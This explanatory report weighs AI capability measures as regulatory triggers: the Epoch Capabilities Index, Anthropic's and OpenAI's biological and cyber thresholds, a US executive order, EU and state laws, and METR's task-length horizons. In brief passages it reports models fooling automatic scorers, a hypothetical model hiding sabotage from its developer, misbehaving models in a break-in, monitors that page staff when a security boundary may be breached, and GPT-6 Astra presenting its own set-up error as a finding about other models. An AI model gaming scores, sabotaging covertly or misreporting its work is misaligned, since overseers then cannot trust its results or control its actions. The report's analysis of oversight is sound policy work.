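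Chojecki also proves that an AAI-3 system will become superintelligent in finite time under certain conditions. These include that the system's rate of self-improvement keeps rising towards its maximum, and that every ability still below its threshold keeps improving at or above some minimum speed. People who doubt that AI will improve itself to superintelligence doubt these conditions, so the theorem is unlikely to change their minds.

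### A single number: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Once the best models score close to 100 percent on a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish between them, and newer models are tested on harder benchmarks that the older ones were never given. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this problem by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI, the research group that runs it.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. As Epoch AI explains, a statistical model estimates a capability for each AI model and a difficulty for each benchmark from all the available results at once. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

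expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model with C equal to D should score 50 percent. If a is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73 percent, and one 30 points above it should score 95 percent. Suppose one model has taken an easy test and a medium one, and another has taken the medium test and a hard one. Their results on the medium test make it possible to compare the easy and hard tests and place both models on the same scale.

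The Epoch Capabilities Index uses arbitrary units. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong post, notes that the scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150. GPT-6 Astra scored 169, and *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174. Epoch AI had earlier found that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year from September 2024. The gain of five points in the two months after Astra's release was roughly twice that pace, but one jump does not establish a new trend.

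*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, presents forecasting and detecting sudden accelerations as two of its main uses. An acceleration matters because it might mean that AI has begun to speed up AI research.

The index is less informative about what a particular model can do. *General capability*, a LessWrong post, compares it to IQ. The step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100, and the size of each step depends on the statistical model. Some benchmarks are also trivial for people and hard for AI, and the post gives this as a reason to doubt that a single scale can measure both people and AI. It proposes estimating four separate skills instead.

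In November 2026, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that Fable and OpenAI's updated Astra roughly tied on the index, but Fable scored 17 points higher on tasks taken from Epoch AI's own work. Neither model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any of these tasks.

### What an average hides

Any scale that combines abilities needs a rule for how far a strength can make up for a weakness. For example, three imaginary systems could be scored out of 100 in the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues use.

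| System | Plain average | Geometric mean | Average with Reynolds's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 in every domain | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 100 in seven, 0 in vision, hearing and speed | 70 | 0 | 78 |
| 100 in seven, 0 in reasoning, knowledge and mathematics | 70 | 0 | 60 |

The plain average doesn't distinguish these three systems, but they pose very different risks. The blind, deaf and slow system can still reason about anything in writing, and a criminal looking for flaws in software would need little else. The system without reasoning, knowledge or mathematics would be almost useless to that criminal. The even system might be only a mediocre help, but it has no gap that would stop it from working alone for a long time, which matters more for the risk of losing control. A threshold of 75 on the plain average would miss all three. The geometric mean is even worse for detecting misuse risk,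 because it gives a zero to the system that could help the criminal most.

The weights in the last column come from *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025), which gives more weight to abilities more closely tied to general intelligence in people. Reasoning gets 14 percent and speed gets 6. Reynolds stresses that the numbers are illustrative. Memory storage gets only 7 percent. Oddly, this means that the paper's main example, a system that can't store new memories, would score 93 if it were perfect at everything else, instead of the 90 it would get with equal weights.

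The paper's other proposal deals with that system better. Reynolds argues that general intelligence includes whatever keeps abilities working together under stress, and would test stability in three ways. Examiners would check whether a system keeps the same pattern of strengths when they change the conditions, whether it remembers what they taught it after one, three and seven days in a fresh session, and whether it makes fewer mistakes over repeated attempts. The geometric mean of the three results is the stability score. Safety duties would then require both breadth and stability:

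| Tier | Weighted score | Stability score | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Above 60% | Above 0.75 | Quarterly assessments and transparency reports |
| B | Above 75% | Above 0.85, with memory above 0.7 after three days | Independent audits and outside attempts to misuse the system |
| C | Above 90% | Above 0.9, with every part above a human-based level | Restrictions on deployment and tests of the system's goals |

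This would make it harder for a company to pass off a brittle system as AGI, but it has a serious flaw as a safety trigger. A system that scores 0.9 on two of the stability tests and 0.2 on memory has a stability score of 0.54, which is below every tier. A model with frozen weights would do even worse on memory, because it loses its notes and tools in the fresh session. Astra could therefore escape even the quarterly assessments, whatever its breadth score, if OpenAI keeps its weights fixed after training. Developers would also have a reason to leave out long-term memory.

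Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Reynolds would discount abilities that depend on outside tools. This has the same drawback in a policy trigger, because an attacker would use the best tools available.

### Scales as triggers

The named levels do poorly on the first of the five tests for a trigger, which is whether evidence can settle the matter. "Most cognitive tasks" and "strong autonomy" invite the same arguments as "AGI", but at several boundaries instead of one. *Four Phases of AGI* describes its phases as blurry bands. It also sets the start of superintelligence at the point where AI would win a power struggle against humanity, which a court could not examine in time. The Epoch index does much better because anyone with the data and the method can calculate it.

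The index is harder to apply early, because outsiders usually can't test a model until its release. A developer could run the benchmarks earlier, but a law would have to require it. Levels can give earlier warning if legislators attach duties to a low level, though doing so usually causes more false alarms.

All these scales are weakest at tracking harm, since breadth and danger don't rise together. A general rating doesn't record the order in which a system gains its skills, which Morris and colleagues warned could matter for safety, for example if the system learned chemical engineering before it learned to reason well about ethics.

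Who decides a system's level is mostly a matter for the law that uses the scale. Under the Future of Life Institute's tiers, national authorities decide, while "Levels of AGI" doesn't specify who should. An outside group calculates the Epoch index, which makes it more independent of developers, though developers produce some of the benchmark results that such an index relies on.

Gaming and revision cause trouble for any published number. Reynolds usefully suggests guarding against gaming by announcing the kinds of test in advance, drawing the actual tests by lottery, and publishing the draw afterwards. Revision is a particular problem for the Epoch index because Epoch AI refits it as new results come in, so a model's score can change even when the model has not. A law that set a limit of 170 would therefore have to name a fixed version of the index, which would become less useful over time,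 like any other benchmark.

*How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) separates AI development that governments should prohibit, which needs definitions as crisp as possible, from systems they should manage, where grey areas are unavoidable. Scales are suited to managing systems. They help people specify which kind of AI they mean and help forecasters track how fast the field is moving. A regulator could also use a scale to decide when to look more closely. For instance, it could require new tests for biological and cyber abilities whenever a developer's new model scores five points above its last one on a fixed version of the index. A false alarm would mean a few weeks of unneeded testing, and the regulator would use the test results, not the index, to decide whether the model needed stronger safeguards.

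## Capability thresholds already in company policies and law

A threshold for a single dangerous ability is based on a way people could be harmed. In the twelve company policies that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares, reaching such a threshold also calls for new safeguards. A developer can't tell from a grade of general ability, such as Level 2 or a score of 169 on Epoch AI's index, how a model could harm people or what safeguards it needs.

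OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria that an ability must meet before the company tracks it closely and gives it a threshold. Testers must be able to measure the ability, and it must have a plausible route to harm. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

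Three areas meet OpenAI's criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in 2025 because its risks did not fit the criteria. It also moved nuclear weapons to a list for further research, partly because studying that danger fully requires classified information.

### One danger, three companies

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that hold sensitive positions and could commit sabotage, and one for the automation of research. It has none for cyberattacks, so biological weapons are the best domain for comparing Anthropic with its rivals.

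OpenAI has two levels in each risk area. A capability is High if it significantly increases an existing danger and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels", and its September 2025 framework has a single level for weapons of mass destruction.

| Threshold | Who gets help | What they could then do | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
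| Anthropic: known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe | Maintain its existing "ASL-3" protections, including filters on dangerous requests and security for the weights |
| Anthropic: novel weapons | A well-funded team | Develop a weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse, without the rare specialist it would otherwise need | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response |
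| OpenAI: High | Novices with a basic technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Secure the model during development, and guard against misuse before release |
| OpenAI: Critical | An expert, or nobody at all | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or leave the model to complete the whole process itself | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | Approve a structured safety argument before general release, and tighten security |

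The first Anthropic threshold and OpenAI's High threshold describe much the same danger, but a model could cross one and not the other. Anthropic asks whether the model can "significantly help", while OpenAI asks whether the model's assistance is "meaningful", and neither company quantifies its term. Google DeepMind's level is closer to a risk threshold because assessors have to estimate expected harm, which depends on how many people would try to build a weapon and how often they would succeed, as well as on what the model can do.

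A threshold based on how much a model helps someone also needs a baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. These fixed dates prevent a company from arguing that its model adds nothing because competitors' models are just as dangerous, an argument that Koessler and colleagues worried about.

However, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change, and it must remain more protective than the other developer.

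Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its whole policy. Earlier versions committed it to bringing the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations unless other companies do too. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

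Some promises remain unconditional. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists the ASL-3 protections among them. Anthropic also promises to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research but lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. This promise applies only while Anthropic believes it still has that lead.

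### How a company reaches a verdict

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, shows how a company decides on a threshold. OpenAI thinks laboratory skill is the main thing that novices who want to make a biological weapon lack, so it ran four tests of whether Astra could supply it. In three of them, Astra exceeded the score that OpenAI had chosen in advance as a warning sign.

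One test has 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Astra scored 56 percent, above the warning level of 31 percent, which is roughly what a virologist at the 80th percentile scores. On a second test, which involves repairing faulty laboratory protocols, Astra scored 41 percent, below the experts' 54 percent. A third test covers the unwritten knowledge that people pick up by doing experiments. Astra scored 63 percent, below the warning level of 80 percent, but it refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90 percent.

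Counting refusals this way makes sense because a criminal might get around them, but it also means safety training can raise a model's danger score. OpenAI classified Astra as High as a precaution and said that laboratory studies with people might change that classification. Astra did not reach the Critical level in any of OpenAI's four tests of the ability to design new biological threats.

OpenAI could therefore reach a decision without having novices try to build a weapon, which would be an impossible experiment. It still had to use judgment, because no rule fixed in advance how many of the four tests a model had to pass. The framework allows for this by treating test scores as one part of the evidence.

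### A threshold reworded after a model met it

*Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026), an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, describes a case from April 2026, when Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, had crossed one of the company's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The threshold covered any model that could "significantly help" certain groups create and deploy such weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that the model met this wording "under a very literal reading", but said it fell short of the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture. Anthropic rewrote the threshold in May.

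Anthropic says it made the revision because the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". The threshold for novel weapons now depends on whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In Anthropic's example, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes uses the model for work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The work includes designing and testing the weapon and working out how to spread it.

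This wording is more precise than "significantly help", because it specifies the team, the missing expert and the baseline. It also appears to set a higher bar, since a model that made the team much faster but could not replace the specialist would arguably have met the old wording but not the new one.

The French nonprofit CeSIA concluded that a minimum safety standard isn't a minimum if each lab can change it on its own. Bello quotes this conclusion from CeSIA's publication on the lack of common standards among AI companies.

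Anthropic can reasonably argue that keeping the old wording would have wasted effort on the wrong systems, if that wording covered models that didn't pose the danger Anthropic had in mind. The change also mattered less in practice than the word "threshold" suggests. Under the July text, crossing the threshold for novel weapons requires Anthropic to extend its existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers, but not to keep the model off the market. Security that could withstand well-resourced attackers, which is much more expensive, appears only among Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry.

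But a better definition does not answer CeSIA's complaint, which is about who changed the threshold and when. Anthropic, which stood to bear the extra duties, decided that the literal meaning was the wrong one and removed it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a change is an honest correction or a convenient one. If Britain raised its drink-drive limit tomorrow, a driver who failed a breath test last night would normally still face prosecution. Anthropic could likewise have held Opus 4.7 to the old wording and applied the new one only to later models, which would have made it easier to see that the correction was not made for convenience.

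### OpenAI's first Critical model

In August 2026, OpenAI had to consider its highest cybersecurity threshold, called Critical. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working "zero-day" exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

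On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all of Astra's tool use. OpenAI took these steps before it had proof that Astra had reached the level, as a buffer is meant to ensure.

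OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers to older tests, so it built a new one from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes expert-led tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built one attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a single file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. On 1 September, Astra became the first model OpenAI had rated as high as Critical.

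One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, so a company that wanted to avoid the label might have argued that its own wording didn't require it. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, although the label also advertised how powerful the model was.

OpenAI then added safeguards. It encrypted saved copies of the model, tested its alignment before allowing internal use, and trained it to resist "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities and planned to include more defenders later.

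OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring also added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covered. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

It is harder to say how much the threshold delayed development. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks but attributes that pause largely to the Hugging Face break-in. It held back its largest run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Smaller runs continued under stricter controls.

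The framework requires a halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had already concluded that its safeguards were sufficient when it formally rated Astra Critical, and it released the model two days after the rating. The halt, which is the framework's strictest consequence, therefore never applied in full. That could mean that early preparation worked, or that a company can avoid a halt by choosing when to issue the rating.

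OpenAI had also said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, when Astra was close to that rating, OpenAI had still not revised the framework but promised to do so. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its new practices as work in progress. OpenAI had defined the Critical threshold years before it was needed, but was still working out the general standard for what should happen once a model reached it.

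### A classified line in Washington

The US government has its own cyber threshold and keeps the details secret. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a category called the "covered frontier model". The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires several agencies to develop classified benchmarks of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, sets the threshold after consulting other officials.

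This solves several problems with company thresholds. The NSA does not sell AI models, it knows what real attackers can do, and developers can't train a model to do well or badly on questions they have never seen. But the secrecy also prevents the public from checking whether the threshold is sensible or whether the NSA applies it consistently across companies. The order allows the government to share its assessments with developers as appropriate but does not require publication.

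The order creates only a voluntary process. Developers may ask the government to assess a model, and may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as the operators of critical infrastructure. Those partners may get the model well before the public does. The order expressly rules out its use to create a licensing requirement.

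In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, pointed out that the order did not define a covered frontier model but gave the agencies until 1 August to do so. The briefing also warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks.

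Astra went through the voluntary review. According to Constantin, Brockman told reporters that the government requested no changes. The officials may have been satisfied with OpenAI's safeguards, but the order gave them no power to block the release if they were not.

The government has also acted more forcefully without using this procedure. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for those abilities, so a developer watching only the published thresholds would not have expected the order.

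### Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act targets capability less directly, by presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities". The developer must then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Developers can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can adjust the figure without new legislation.

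The computation threshold decides only which models the rules cover. To address what those models can do, the law relies on a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. The code requires companies to base their risk tiers on what models can do, but Bello notes that the companies define those tiers themselves. Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore follow the same code and still have to apply different safeguards.

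Timing is also a weakness. The Commission can run its own evaluations only once a model is on the market, as Constantin points out. By then, the developer may have used the model internally for months. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing, so an inspection that began at release would have missed it.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed, a site that covers the AI industry. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain how they decide whether a model has abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute defines that risk by its outcome (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident) and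 lets companies choose the capability thresholds.

SB 53 adds penalties and a disclosure requirement that a voluntary policy lacks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. A large developer can still change its capability thresholds, but if it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

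However, the framework that the law enforces may not be the one people argue about. OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how it meets the Californian and European requirements. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach, with practices that go beyond the law. The legal risk process in the new framework covers released models, and covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that involve evading oversight. Anthropic similarly uses a plain-language meaning of "catastrophic risk" in its scaling policy and deals with the statutory definition in separate compliance documents. A company might therefore weaken a well-known voluntary threshold without changing anything the attorney general can enforce.

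New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53, and amendments have brought the two closer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days in most cases. Federal law may soon replace the states' role. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes an OpenAI proposal for a federal law that would adopt the approach of recent and pending state laws, including those of California and New York.

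### Who can move the line?

These triggers do better than "AGI" on the first of the five tests, because someone can decide whether a model meets them. OpenAI decided within weeks that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. These triggers also track harm much more closely than a general scale does. They do less well on the tests of independence and revision.

| Trigger | Who draws the line | Who judges a model against it | Who can move it |
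|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer | Its board, after consulting a trust that helps choose the board |
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI | An internal group of company leaders | OpenAI |
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA director | The NSA director | The NSA director |
| EU computation threshold | EU legislators | The developer first, then the Commission | The Commission |
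| Risk tiers under the EU code | Each company | Each company, with the Commission supervising | Each company |
| Capability thresholds under SB 53 | Each company | Each company | Each company, with a published justification |

Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal checks. Anthropic's board and trust must approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing, and the trust can demand an outside review. At OpenAI, a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions, but the leaders can reject the safety group's recommendations.

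Internal checks also depend on staff whom the company can reassign. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whichever account is right, outsiders cannot guarantee that the people who apply a company's thresholds will still be in those jobs when a model reaches one.

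A company may revise its policy often and still be acting in good faith. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Anthropic (2026) lists every version and the reason for each change, which makes the revisions unusually easy to criticise. It admits that in the policy's first year, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic then extended the deadline to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. The explanation is plausible, but the company that missed the deadline was again the one that changed it.

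A threshold can be set at the wrong level even if it never changes. Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, took no part in the Hugging Face break-in, so the models that did were below OpenAI's highest threshold at the time. OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by High models in large-scale internal use, but the company's monitoring did not cover every training run and test in which models used tools. A capability threshold can fail to give enough warning if the safeguards required below it have gaps.

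*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked 166 experts in 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, and they generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies don't meet that standard because the companies set their own thresholds. The American order doesn't meet it either, because the government sets the threshold alone. Since the benchmarks are classified, the NSA could change its threshold without anyone outside the government noticing.

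## How long a task an AI can finish alone

A chatbot that answers one question at a time leaves most of the work and decisions to a person. People have fewer chances to notice a mistake or stop a crime when an agent finishes a long project alone. The length of task an AI can complete unaided is therefore an obvious candidate for a capability threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calls its measure of this length the time horizon.

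An AI system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. Task length is the time a human expert needs to do the task, so the horizon measures difficulty, not how long the system can keep running. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with an eight-hour horizon might finish an eight-hour task in an hour or two.

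### How METR measures it

METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and an automatic scorer. The set it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks. One of them, training a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories), takes a person about 45 minutes, according to The Decoder. Training an image model to withstand deliberately misleading pictures takes about four hours.

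Each task has to be a single piece of work that is hard to split up. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system is a better example of a long task, since each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that each task typically gets about four attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had too few usable timings and used an expert's estimate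 instead.

Next, METR gives the model tools and runs it on every task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the model fooled the scorer instead of doing the work, and correct those results. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's successes and failures:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. The 50 percent horizon is h, because when t equals h the exponent is zero and p is one half. The slope β is how steeply success falls each time the length of the task doubles. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate q:

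t(q) = h × 2^(−ln(q / (1 − q)) / β)

Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6. At an 80 percent success rate, the odds of success, q / (1 − q), are 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings. Halving 16 hours 2.3 times leaves about 3.2 hours, so raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 percent shortens the model's horizon from two working days to one morning.

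### How reliable must it be?

A rule that gives a task length but no success rate would be almost meaningless. The middle column below continues the example. The last column uses a simpler theory, which the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, counted in the time a human would take, so the agent has a half-life, like a radioactive substance.

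| Required success rate | Horizon from the logistic curve | Horizon with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 5.2 hours |
| 90% | 1.3 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 5 minutes | 14 minutes |

The two columns agree at 50 percent only because the example starts there, and at 99 percent they differ by a factor of three. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) recounts that Ord later dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate, after further analysis suggested that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. But the paper also argues that curves of success against task length can't establish this, because the same curve would appear if some long tasks suited agents better than others.

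A legislator who wants to know how long a task an AI can finish with 99 percent reliability can't work it out from the 50 percent figure. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent figure because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result.

The right success rate for measuring a model's time horizon depends on the harm. A 50 percent rate is enough for a criminal who can see whether an attack worked and try again. Retrying helps less than it would if attempts were independent, in which case three tries at 50 percent would succeed at least once 88 percent of the time. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with the tasks that had mixed results.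 A model trying to hide sabotage from its developer might get only one chance, since a single clumsy attempt could alert the staff, so the horizon at a high success rate is more informative for that danger.

A rule that requires a higher success rate would also take effect later. If horizons double about every 3.6 months, the pace METR reported in November 2026, and the slope is 0.6, a rule requiring 80 percent success on day-long tasks would take effect about eight months later than one requiring 50 percent.

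### Seven years of doubling

METR's original paper, published in March 2025, covered 13 leading models released since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports the paper's finding that the length of task an AI can finish alone doubled every seven months, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR enlarged the task set and estimated a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period and a little over four months since 2023.

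*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the new figures, calculated that the most recent models were improving tenfold a year. It predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. METR had found no such slowdown by November 2026.

| Model | When METR published the estimate | 50% horizon |
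|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | Above 16 hours (no precise figure) |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026, with new tasks | About a work week |

Even specialists have underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one in five chance that it would exceed 40. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra thought this forecast much too conservative.

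By May, METR had warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable, because only five of its 228 tasks took that long or longer. Mythos Preview was the first model to score in that range, and METR gave no precise estimate for it. In September, METR's page still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

On 20 November, METR published an update with longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents it as evidence on whether AI could speed up AI research. Its full title also says these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

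### The level is shakier than the trend

The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 hours to 66 hours, which is well over a working week. A rule with a threshold of one working day would have applied to the model if it used the central estimate of 12 hours, but not if it used the bottom of the range.

The main cause is a shortage of long tasks with reliable timings. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the rest had estimated times. Small choices in the analysis also begin to matter as models come close to completing the whole set. When METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 percent, while those of older models changed less.

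The human timings are also biased, partly in opposite directions. METR's testers are new to the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, and would probably work faster on one they knew. This makes the tasks look longer, and the models better, than a comparison with experienced staff would. However, METR also discards the attempts in which people failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for those failures would raise the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers could raise or lower a horizon by a factor of 2.3.

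In every version of that analysis, though, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles all the horizons but doesn't change how fast they grow. METR may, however, have used stronger testers for harder tasks, which would distort the trend as well as the horizons, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

This is good news for forecasters, who mostly need the trend. A policy trigger needs the level, which is much less certain.

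Nguyen and Fithian also found that equal steps in human time are not equal steps in difficulty for an AI. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for the models. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A regulator who asked for new tests each time the length of task an AI could finish doubled would have received several notices in quick succession for very little progress. Outside that range, the relationship between human time and difficulty was close to a straight line, but their data came from the older tasks, so it may not hold for tasks that take weeks.

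### From tidy tasks to real work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs because the instructions are complete, nobody else is involved, and a program can score the result. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score much lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic checks do. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

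*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gives agents 108 tasks in everyday software, with lengths estimated by two people. GPT-5.5 fully completed 24 percent of the tasks under 45 minutes, 17 percent of those lasting roughly 90 to 135 minutes, and none of those above about 165 minutes. It didn't reach 50 percent even on the shortest group, so the task length at which it would succeed half the time on this benchmark was probably well under 45 minutes. GPT-6 Astra later scored 72.6 percent, but that score is comparable only if OpenAI also gave no credit for partly finished tasks.

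The November update added tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one that required models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, such as code and mathematics, but this is harder where success is vague or takes months to become clear.

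Epoch AI, the group behind the capabilities index, tested models on its own staff's work. The first round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded each result by the criteria they would apply to a colleague, and a score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

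The failures often came from poor judgment. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented this as an important finding about the models, though its own set-up was at fault. Fable crammed so much into a chart that it was hard to read, although it had many examples of Epoch AI's simpler style. Coding and data analysis went better.

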